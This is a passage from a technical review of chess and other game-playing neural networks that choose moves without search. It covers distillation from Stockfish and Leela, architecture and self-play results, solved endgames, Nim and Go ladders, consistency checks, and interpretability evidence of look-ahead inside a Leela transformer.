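The failure to finish won games comes largely from the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves, but the dataset records every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five look the same to the student. In a game against a human, the smallest network passed over a mate in three for a check that allowed mate in five. Since the network has no record of its earlier plan, it can switch between winning plans without completing any of them, until it draws or makes a losing mistake. Search would often hide this defect by finding the mate, but labels that included the distance to mate would address it directly.

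By contrast, a more accurate teacher made no visible difference. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish between 50 and 500 milliseconds to label each move and trained a small student on each set of labels. The student solved 84.0% of 1,000 puzzles after training on the 50-millisecond labels and 83.3% after training on the 500-millisecond labels, a difference well within chance. A student that small could not benefit from the extra search behind its labels.

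The mix of training positions mattered much more. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicates, so that a common opening position counted no more than one from a single game. When they restored the natural frequencies, the small student's puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. In theory, common positions can crowd out rare ones, and here the effect was large in practice but easy to avoid by removing duplicates.

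The form of the labels also affects playing strength. With the same number of training examples, a network trained to evaluate positions played about 260 points better than one trained only on Stockfish's best moves. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the best move alone discards too much information about the alternatives. The evaluating network also has the advantage of evaluating every legal move before choosing, while the other network chooses after a single evaluation.

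Adding layers is the natural way to let a network calculate further in one pass. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. These results suggest that depth alone will not let a network of this size replace search. Additional sequential steps may still help, since the deeper networks had to have narrower layers.

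### A better network

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers argued that many common methods of encoding position in a transformer suit text better than a chessboard, because they reduce attention between inputs that are far apart. Opposite corners of the board are as far apart as two squares can be, yet a bishop can move between them in one turn.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and lets the network adjust the connections between squares according to the position. In small networks of similar size, this adjustment added 83 Elo points compared with a basic encoding of the squares. The largest network, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and was trained on games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. It takes the current position and the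 previous seven as input.

They compared it with the ChessBench students in a new tournament, fixing the rating of the 270-million-parameter student at 2,299 as before:

| Network and way of choosing moves | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, value of each legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Older convolutional Leela network, policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
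| Older convolutional Leela network, value | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| ChessBench student, 270 million | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |

With a single evaluation per move, Leela-CF is rated 75 points higher than the ChessBench student and uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points, so the size of the lead is much less certain than the reduction in computation. Leela-CF's policy solves slightly fewer puzzles than the student, which suggests that a higher rating doesn't always come with a better puzzle score.

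The tournament did not include Leela-CF with search, so the gap between its strength with and without search is unknown. Monroe and colleagues did, however, test Leela-CF inside the full Leela engine in place of the older convolutional network. It added between 105 and 112 points at each of three time limits, with 2,000 games per limit. Without search, the same replacement had added 278 points. A better network therefore seems to help more when it plays without search, so the gap has probably narrowed, though by less than 278 points because the engine with search improved too.

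### Self-play without search

Miłosz and colleagues used self-play without search to further train a Leela network that matches Leela-CF in size and puzzle accuracy. For 2,000 training steps, the network played 1,024 games at a time against itself, and training raised the probability of moves that led to better positions. The main version also penalized the network for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising.

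The best-rated version gained 16.6 Elo points, give or take 8.3, and scored 52% over 1,000 games against the original. Even this small gain is probably an overestimate, because it is the largest from many configurations and Miłosz and colleagues ran each one only once.

The puzzles show more clearly what this training can repair. With the penalty and a sampling rule that plays more decisively once a game is nearly settled, the network solved 1,405 puzzles that the original had failed and lost 383 that the original had solved. Miłosz and colleagues then looked at all 6,840 puzzle positions in which the original network had chosen a wrong move:

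| Rank of the solution in the original network | Share corrected by self-play |
|---|---|
| Second | 29% |
| Third | 11% |
| Fourth or fifth | About 5% |
| Sixth or lower | 0% |

The solution ranked second in 71% of these positions, so most failures were near misses. Where self-play corrected the error, the original network had typically given its own move a probability 6.5 percentage points higher than the solution's, compared with 24 points where the error remained. Self-play recovered none of the 390 solutions to which the original network gave a probability below 5%. Self-play can reinforce only the moves it tries, so it has little chance of recovering a move to which the network gives almost no probability. A tree search that starts from the same probabilities has a similar problem, but enough simulations can overcome it.

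Sometimes the network's value estimate already favors a puzzle's solution even though its policy prefers another move. In one puzzle, the original network's policy ranked a winning queen sacrifice third, although the network evaluated the resulting position as a certain win. Choosing moves by value would have found the sacrifice, which helps explain why Leela-CF solves 97.2% of puzzles when it plays by value and only 93.5% when it plays by policy.

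#### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same original network directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps, keeping the test puzzles out of the training data. This produced by far the best puzzle solver in the study and by far the weakest player in the main comparison:

| Version | All puzzles | Hardest puzzles | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
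| Original network | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Self-play, main version | 94.9% | 62.7% | +11.7 |
| Self-play, rewarded for spreading its probabilities | 94.9% | 62.3% | −5.8 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258.0 |

Against the original, the puzzle-trained network won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this result to the mismatch between puzzle positions and those in the network's own games. A puzzle always contains a winning move, often a sacrifice, whereas most positions in a game do not. A network trained only on puzzles may learn to look for a winning tactic in positions that call for a quiet move. Whatever the cause, a high score on difficult positions does not guarantee good play in ordinary ones.

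The ChessBench results show a milder form of the same discrepancy. The largest student's tournament rating is 171 points below that of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, although the student solves almost as many puzzles (95.4% against 95.6%). Puzzle scores alone would make the search appear to add almost nothing.

### Predicting future positions

A student might learn to predict the line that a search would find, rather than run the search itself. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a seven-million-parameter transformer to output Stockfish's best move, the position after it, Stockfish's reply, and so on, for four moves in total, counting both sides. Their program, DiffuSearch, is a diffusion model that starts with the whole sequence blank and fills it in over 20 passes, so its predictions about later moves can influence its choice of the first.

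After training on 100,000 games, DiffuSearch was rated 1,995 and solved 58.5% of puzzles. A network of the same design trained only on the best move was rated 1,467 and solved 20.8%. The teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2,689 in the same tournament, so DiffuSearch closed 43% of the rating gap between the simpler student and Stockfish.

DiffuSearch also beat a conventional tree search with 100 simulations, which reached only 1,469. That search was unusually weak. It added just two points to the policy network that guided it, probably because it relied on a poor value network. The value network scored only 1,078 when used alone to choose moves. AlphaZero's search adds hundreds of points because its value estimates are much better. DiffuSearch's win is therefore little evidence about whether predicting the future can replace a good search.

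A further experiment, with 10,000 training games, casts doubt on how much DiffuSearch plans:

| What the student predicted after the best move | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |
| Stockfish's moves without the positions | 15.1% |

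Random future moves produced about 90% of the improvement, as long as the positions followed from them. The student seems to have benefited mainly from learning how moves change the board, and only a little from seeing good continuations. Its predicted lines were also unreliable. Nearly all of its first moves were legal, but only half of its fourth moves were. Predictions improved with more training data.

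DiffuSearch also makes multiple passes, 20 in all, which give it more sequential steps than an ordinary network of the same depth. Ye and colleagues found that extra passes helped less than extra layers. They used only a hundredth as many games as ChessBench contains, and the method remains untested at the larger scale.

### How much of the gap has closed

Chess networks have become substantially stronger without search. On the ChessBench scale, AlphaZero's network is rated 1,777 with one evaluation per move and Leela-CF is rated 2,374, while Leela with 400 simulations is rated 2,858. Better networks and training have thus closed about 600 of the 1,081 points (55%) between AlphaZero's network without search and Leela with search.

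This estimate combines two tournaments that share only some programs, so it could easily be off by a hundred points. For example, Monroe and Chalmers took their rating of 1,620 for AlphaZero's policy from the ChessBench study, but the current version of that study lists 1,777.

Increasing size alone looks like an inefficient way to close the rest of the gap. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points to the ChessBench student, and the next doubling, to 270 million, added 40. If every further doubling also added 40 points, the student would need about ten more doublings, to some 300 billion parameters, to match its teacher. Running it would then take far more computation than the search it was meant to replace. Leela-CF's better design added more points than the doubling to 270 million did, with fewer parameters and less computation.

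The gap between a network and a search that uses the same network is harder to close, because every improvement to the network also strengthens the search. In ChessBench, this gap was 566 points for the Leela network. If the gains from replacing Leela's convolutional network are a guide, the new design cut the gap by roughly 170 points. That leaves the network several hundred points behind even short searches, and further behind the long searches used in computer chess championships.

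### What an average rating hides

The remaining errors are concentrated in positions that require long calculation. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Leela network on forced mates, using 20,000 positions for each length up to four moves and 4,465 for mates in five. They counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate.

| Moves to mate | Positions solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
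|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The network solves fewer long mates partly because they give it more chances to go wrong, and partly because the first move is much harder to find. After a correct first move in a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four. If it solves that as often as other mates in four, it must be finding the first move in 58.0 / 77.2 = 75.1% of cases. The same calculation gives 98.9% for mates in two. Self-play raised accuracy on mates in four to only 81.4%.

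The average also obscures positions that a network evaluates more accurately than a search does. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela was losing but could build a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its own position as clearly winning, and it continued to do so for more than 100 moves. Stockfish was not this network's teacher, so this is not a case of a student outdoing its own teacher, but it shows that even a long search can fail to make up for poor evaluation of the positions it reaches.

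Two networks with similar ratings can also differ in how varied their play is. When Miłosz and colleagues removed the penalty from self-play, the network's rating rose by 9.8 points, about as much as with the penalty. But it gave 99.9% of its probability to a single sequence for the first two moves by each side, which would make it easy to prepare for. If it sampled moves from its probabilities, its typical chance of completing a mate in five would be 1%, compared with 16% for the original network. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that opponents who play their own student repeatedly may find its weaknesses, because it nearly always plays the same move in the same position. None of these ratings comes from games against opponents who were looking for weaknesses.

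## Rare positions and games with known answers

Ratings and puzzle scores reveal little about how a policy plays in rare positions. Testing this requires a game small enough to solve, or positions shown to differ from the training data.

### Value errors that search hides

Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on three solved games: noughts and crosses, the same game on a 4 × 4 board, and Connect Four. Ordinary noughts and crosses has so few positions that they could compare the network's value estimate with the true result in every one. With search, the program soon played perfectly, but many of the network's value estimates were wrong.

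The error is the squared difference between the network's estimate and the result. An estimate of 0 gives an error of at most 1, an error above 1 means that the network favored the wrong player, and mistaking a certain win for a certain loss gives an error of 4. About 4% of positions had an error above 3. Errors were largest in positions that training had visited rarely or never. The average generalization error was 1.44, which is higher than if the network had output 0 for every position.

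As a control, Grupen and colleagues started training games from random legal positions, so that the network saw every position many times. The large value errors almost disappeared, which is good evidence that rarity had caused them. But the contradictions between policy and value were worse than in the ordinary program, at least on the study's measure.

That measure can be high even when the policy plays perfectly. It turns the values of the positions after each move into probabilities proportional to e^v, then takes the KL divergence between these and the program's move probabilities. Because v lies between −1 and +1, the best move can never get more than about 7.4 times the probability of the worst. If one move wins and four lose, perfect values give the winning move a probability of only 65%, so a policy that always plays it has a divergence of 0.43 nats, although the two outputs agree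 completely. If five moves all draw, a policy that always picks the same one has a divergence of 1.61 nats. The averages on badly judged positions, 1.41 in 4 × 4 noughts and crosses and 0.98 in Connect Four, are no higher than such harmless cases can produce. The individual positions where the two outputs contradict each other are clearer evidence.

Search hides these faults in two ways. Near the end of a game, it reaches finished positions, where the rules determine the result and the value estimate no longer matters. It also keeps the program on sensible lines of play, which avoid most of the positions that the network misjudges. To reach those positions, Grupen and colleagues had the program play itself 100,000 times, always choosing the move with the lowest probability after search. In 4 × 4 noughts and crosses, this uncovered 10,241 endgame positions where all three networks they had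 trained had an error above 1. In Connect Four, it uncovered 52,768. These counts do not give an error rate without the number of positions examined.

Their remedy is to have the program sometimes choose moves by value during training, and to add rotated or reflected copies of positions on which the value estimate is inconsistent. On the badly judged positions, the average error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in the 4 × 4 game and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. Some of that improvement may be an artefact, since any new network would probably do better on positions chosen because another network misjudged them.

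### Chess endgames with perfect answers

Chess is unsolved, but endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) uses them to test Leela on endgames with three and four pieces. It includes only positions in which the choice of move affects the result, and counts a mistake whenever Leela's move turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. It compares play without search to play with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Haque's 2021 master's thesis, which has the same title, adds total mistake counts for the two longer searches and a sample from one five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen).

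| Network and search | Mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions | Four-piece error rate | Five-piece error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong network, no search | 47,581 | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| Strong network, 400 simulations | 714 | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| Strong network, 800 simulations | 249 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| Strong network, 1,600 simulations | 89 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |
| Early network, no search | 2,061,880 | 10.0% | – |
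| Early network, 1,600 simulations | 79,991 | 0.39% | – |

A search of 400 simulations removes 98.5% of the strong network's mistakes with four pieces and 95% with five. Adding the fifth piece multiplies the network's error rate by eight without search and by about 25 with it. However, Haque chose this five-piece endgame partly because its wins take many moves, so the extra piece is not the only difference.

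Training can also replace a lot of search. The strong network makes fewer mistakes without search than the early network saved after 60 updates makes with 1,600 simulations.

These rates are specific to one network. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) set Leela to a rating of 2,850 to match Stockfish. Without search, Leela missed 0.96% of wins with king and queen against a lone king, an endgame that club players can win, while Haque's strong network missed none.

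In a few positions, search replaces a correct move with a mistake. Haque and colleagues describe one in which each side has a king and a pawn. The strong network gives the winning pawn advance a slightly higher probability than a king move that only draws (35.6% to 34.8%), but its value estimate is higher after the king move (0.15 to 0.11). Searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all choose the king move. At about 2,200 simulations, the search reaches positions in which both pawns have become queens and the network's value estimate indicates a near-certain win. From 2,700, the program plays the pawn advance. In another position, with five pieces, a winning move leads for the first 36 simulations, but the search does not settle on a winning move again until after 80,187. A student trained on an 800-simulation search of either position would learn the teacher's mistake.

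### Boards left out of training

Nobody counted how often each tablebase position appeared in Leela's training. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) deliberately removed from the ChessBench data every board that only pawn promotion can produce, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same color. This removed about 2.5 million of 528 million boards. The researchers then trained a student with about 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move, without forcing its moves to be legal.

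| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boards | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Random boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
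| Puzzles on the excluded types of board | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |

The student is far better at following the rules on strange boards than at choosing moves there. In all of its rare illegal moves in the puzzles, it moves a pinned piece, which must stay where it is to shield its king.

Agreement with Stockfish falls by 26 percentage points on boards with extra pieces but by only 3 on unusual puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the 3-point drop could be due to chance. The share of puzzles solved from start to finish falls from 58.8% to 54.7%, which is also close to what chance could produce.

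The contrast probably has more to do with the number of good moves on the boards than with the boards themselves. Each move in a Lichess puzzle is an "only move", meaning that any alternative would be considerably worse, so a mismatch with Stockfish is nearly always a mistake. On other boards a mismatch may be harmless. A player with three queens often has dozens of winning moves, although Mészáros and colleagues suggest that late positions offer fewer good moves, which should make agreement easier. Stockfish may rank those winning moves by little more than which one mates soonest, so the drop from 56% to 30% mixes worse moves with different moves that win just as surely. Measuring how much each move lowers the chance of winning would separate the two, as would training a second student with the excluded boards left in.

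The shuffled starting positions show the opposite pattern. The student seldom matches Stockfish's first choice but usually picks one of its top ten moves, partly because a starting position has at most about 20 legal moves.

Complete games avoid the problem of counting good moves. The student finished 115 points above a deliberately weakened Stockfish ("level 2") in standard chess, but 124 points below it in Chess960. Stockfish's search works equally well from any starting position, so the swing of about 240 points suggests that the student plays worse in unfamiliar positions. On Lichess, the student's ratings were almost equal: 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, which help them less when the pieces start on different squares.

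### Nim and parity

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can work out who should win by writing each heap's size in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, some move makes all the counts even and wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary sizes are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first and last columns have odd counts, and the only winning move is to remove the whole heap of nine.

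The rule depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even), so seeing only part of a position gives no clue to who is winning. Suppose the largest heap, which can hold from zero to nine counters, is hidden. Whatever the other four heaps contain, exactly one of those ten sizes makes the position lost for the player to move, so seeing the four does not change the odds. In chess, by contrast, it is usually still possible to tell who is ahead when a corner of the board is covered.

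In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the policy picked winning moves far more often than random choice did. With seven, it was barely distinguishable from random, and the program's rating against its own earlier versions stopped rising. The value network's accuracy fell from 90% with five heaps to about 50% with seven. However, since one five-heap position in ten is lost, a network that predicted a win for every five-heap position would also score 90%.

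When both outputs are uninformative, the search gets correct values only where it reaches the end of the game. Elsewhere it spreads its visits with almost no guidance and averages meaningless values. The seven-heap game starts with 49 legal moves, and the program ran 100 simulations before choosing each move, or about two per legal opening move. The resulting visit counts became the next training targets. A much larger search would have been a better teacher, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a student could learn seven-heap Nim.

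The failure comes from the difficulty of learning the rule from examples, not from the limit on a network's depth. Parity belongs to TC⁰, so the theorems on depth do not rule it out, and Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, which can in principle track parity one counter at a time. Wrong labels make the rule harder to learn, and the early games of self-play produce many of them. If training had lasted 500 rounds of 100 games, each of the 3,840 five-heap positions would have come up about 130 times on average, often enough for the program to memorize many of them. With seven heaps there are 645,120 positions, and each would have come up about once.

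A player can win from the usual starting position without knowing the rule. Zhou and Riis call such a player a "champion", and reserve "expert" for one that finds the best move in every legal position. If the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two. Every later move removes exactly one heap, so even random play then wins. A program could learn that single opening move and never lose from this start, without learning anything about parity. Grupen and colleagues' program was a champion at noughts and crosses, but its value network was far from expert.

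Go endgames pose a related problem, because the board often divides into separate small battles whose values a player must compare exactly. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 composed endgames with known solutions. Its strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of them without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. As visits increased further, up to 102,400, accuracy stopped improving steadily and eventually declined. In one problem KataGo never found the only winning move. Husna and Müller attributed many of the mistakes to poor estimates of the relative values of similar moves. On easier positions from the ends of such games, KataGo reached 98.3% accuracy with 100 visits.

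### Ladders and other long forced lines

A ladder in Go is a chase that zigzags diagonally across the board. The attacker leaves a group of stones with one liberty (an empty point next to it), threatening to capture it. The defender adds a stone to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes one away again. The defender loses the whole group if the chase reaches the edge, but the group usually escapes if it meets another of the defender's stones first. Each player has one sensible move at every step, so a beginner can read a ladder by tracing the diagonal, even when it lasts dozens of moves.

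Ladders are hard for a network because the outcome can depend on a single stone at the far side of the board, and hard for a search because they are long. Each simulation adds one position to the tree, so following a 50-move ladder to its end takes at least 50 simulations along the same line. A search of 800 simulations is large enough to do this, but only if the network's probabilities and values keep directing it along that line.

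Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go, but Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that *ELF OpenGo*, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, also learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them, even though it won all 20 of its games against top professionals. KataGo avoids part of the problem by computing ladders with ordinary code and giving the results to its network as an input.

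#### Plaskett's puzzle

The best-known example of this kind of failure in chess is an endgame composed by Gijs van Breukelen, which the grandmaster James Plaskett showed to players at a 1987 tournament. Of them, only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White begins with a knight check and soon gives up the knight while already behind in material. In a corrected version, White forces mate in 15 moves.

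In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Leela the corrected puzzle. Leela searched 60 million nodes without finding the mate. It used 92.5% of them on a knight capture and 7.4% on the correct move, which was also a knight move. The network's prior gave the capture 15.8% and the correct move 7.4%. Stockfish found the mate in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor.

The poor prior explains only part of the imbalance in visits. If the search had valued the two moves equally, the capture's prior, about twice as high, would have earned it about twice as many visits. It got more than twelve times as many, so most of the imbalance must come from the value estimates. Until the search finds the whole mate, White appears only to be giving away pieces.

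When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes, roughly a hundredth of what Stockfish needed from the same position. Leela's original search had spent 7.4% of its nodes on that move, or 4.4 million, which is not far short of 5.5 million. At that share, Leela would have needed about 74 million nodes in all. The network's misjudgement meant that finding the solution would take many times more nodes, but the solution was perhaps still within reach.

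Zhou and Riis report a shorter example from a game between Leela and Stockfish. White had a forced mate in five, and Leela missed it even after searching a million nodes. The network had given the correct first move a fairly high probability, 16.5%, and valued it almost as highly as the move it preferred. The difficulty must therefore have come later in the sequence, where a search that averages its results can take a long time to find one decisive line. Traditional engines, which compare lines by their best replies, usually find such mates almost at once.

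### Consistency checks

Most chess positions have no known answer, but some pairs of positions must have the same one. If a program evaluates the two differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela, which searched 400 nodes per position. Leela's evaluations range from −1 to +1, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score.

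| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

The rotated boards are random arrangements of pieces, while the other positions come from a database of games. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference over seven transformations of each random board. The low rate in the last row probably reflects the program's design, since AlphaZero-style networks see the board from the side of the player to move. Some failures would lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela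 estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to zero after that move.

More search reduces failures, but slowly. Searching eight times as many nodes cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so halving them takes roughly two to four times the computation. In the four-piece endgames, by comparison, running four times as many simulations cut mistakes by a factor of eight.

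Deliberately looking for failures uncovers more of the serious ones. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies. With 1,600 nodes per position, it raised the share of boards with a difference above 0.75 from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2% in three runs. The share with a difference above 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%, so a test that used only the lower threshold would have made the algorithm look ineffective.

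### Separating rarity, length and the kind of calculation

Plaskett's puzzle is rare, long and full of odd moves, so it can't show which of these caused Leela to fail. Haque comes closest to separating rarity from length, by grouping endgame positions by the number of moves to mate. (For drawn positions, this is the number of moves to mate after the losing move that holds out longest.) Without search, the network made the most mistakes at distances for which few positions exist, even when the mate was close. With 400 simulations, mistakes remained only at long distances, regardless of how common those distances were. Search therefore corrects errors due to rarity when it can reach the end of the line. However, the number of positions at each distance is only a proxy for how often they appeared in training.

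A long line is a problem when the positions along it look level or bad until near the end, as they do in Plaskett's puzzle. The longest win in Haque's five-piece endgame takes 131 moves, counting both sides, but the network's top choice is a winning move from the start and the search never changes it. The network only has to rate the next position as good. Ladders are the clearest case of loss through length, because they come up constantly in Go, so rarity cannot explain why a network learns them so late.

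In noughts and crosses, the control with random starting positions suggests that rarity caused the large value errors, and more varied training data nearly eliminated them. In Nim, by contrast, games are short (about 16 moves for seven heaps under random play) and every position follows the same rule. Most Nim positions are rare only in the sense that the network has to learn each one separately, because it does not generalize from one to the next. Training on more games would let it memorize more positions, but each extra heap multiplies the number it has to memorize by more than ten.

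## What look-ahead remains inside the student network

A student that finds a forced mate in a single forward pass may have learned to calculate future moves within the network, or it may have learned only which moves usually succeed in similar positions. Ratings and puzzle scores can't distinguish the two, because both can produce the same move. Several researchers have therefore examined the networks' internal calculations.

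Most of this work concerns a single Leela network, a transformer with 15 layers. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), the network's developers trained it on the results of searches by an earlier network, so it is a distilled student. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores for a particular square.

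### Traces of future moves

Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller Leela network does not. Each puzzle has a single best line, which includes the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's follow-up and sometimes further moves. If the network computes this line, it might store information about the follow-up on that move's destination square.

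Activation patching tests whether the network's choice depends on such information. The experimenters run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They pick alterations that change this network's choice but barely affect the smaller network's, so that simple features of the position are unlikely to explain the difference. They then copy the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and run the remaining layers.

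At layer 10, patching the follow-up's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter, unsurprisingly. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

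Ablation removes a connection instead of replacing activations. An attention head is part of a layer that passes information between squares, using a 64 × 64 table of weights. In L12H12, one of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single weight that carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. They also found heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking the information that leaves the follow-up's landing square through the heads for the matching piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines.

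A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from the network's activations, predicted the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights. This shows only that the information is present. The evidence that the output depends on it comes from patching and ablation.

The results apply to puzzles chosen to make look-ahead likely. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before selection. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also tested only the best line in each puzzle, so they found look-ahead but did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

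### How far ahead the evidence reaches

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for the player's third and fourth moves in the same network. The fourth move, the seventh counting both sides, seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes predicted that move's landing square with low accuracy, though better than in a random network. Miłosz and colleagues found that accuracy on forced mates dropped at a similar distance in another Leela network.

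The evidence that the network looks ahead to the player's third move depends on the type of line. Patching that move's landing square had a strong effect when each of the opponent's replies landed on the square the player had just moved to. It had almost no effect when the player's third move landed where the opponent had just moved, as in a recapture. Head L12H12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 mattered most in lines that do not. Cruz found that L12H12 responds to the same pattern of squares at different points in a line, which suggests a reusable mechanism, but accepts that these methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

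The best evidence that the network compares lines comes from 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the follow-up to one of them often made the network more likely to choose the other. In a tree search, the opponent's best reply often decides whether a move works. But when the opponent's reply landed on a square not shared with other moves in the line, patching showed no significant direct role for it, although probes could partly decode it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

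### Solutions that disappear

When the network fails a puzzle, either its look-ahead has failed or something else has outweighed it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by reading out a move choice at every layer. Their method, which extends the logit lens, switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the activations to the network's usual output stage.

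When each of these readouts is used as a separate player, playing strength rises from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,117 after the twelfth, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the whole network. Progress within a single position is less steady. In one puzzle, the winning knight sacrifice first becomes the top-ranked move halfway through the network. A queen check that loses the queen then replaces it, followed by a quiet rook move, and finally the sacrifice again, with a probability of 88%.

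In other puzzles, the solution ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves of the solution had been played.

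The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead. Selecting hard puzzles raises the share of sacrifices, but even in the 10,000 ordinary puzzles from ChessBench, sacrifices are more common in forgotten puzzles (57%) than in solved ones (26%).

Traces of look-ahead remain in the forgotten puzzles. Patching gives the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and probes predict the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. To test whether the lost solutions depended on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the solution still led at the penultimate layer. When they removed the single weight in L12H12, the solution lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8%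 when they removed the head's most active other weight. Removing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on how many of the solutions depended on look-ahead, because information can take other routes. Still, simpler pattern recognition could have produced many of the remaining solutions.

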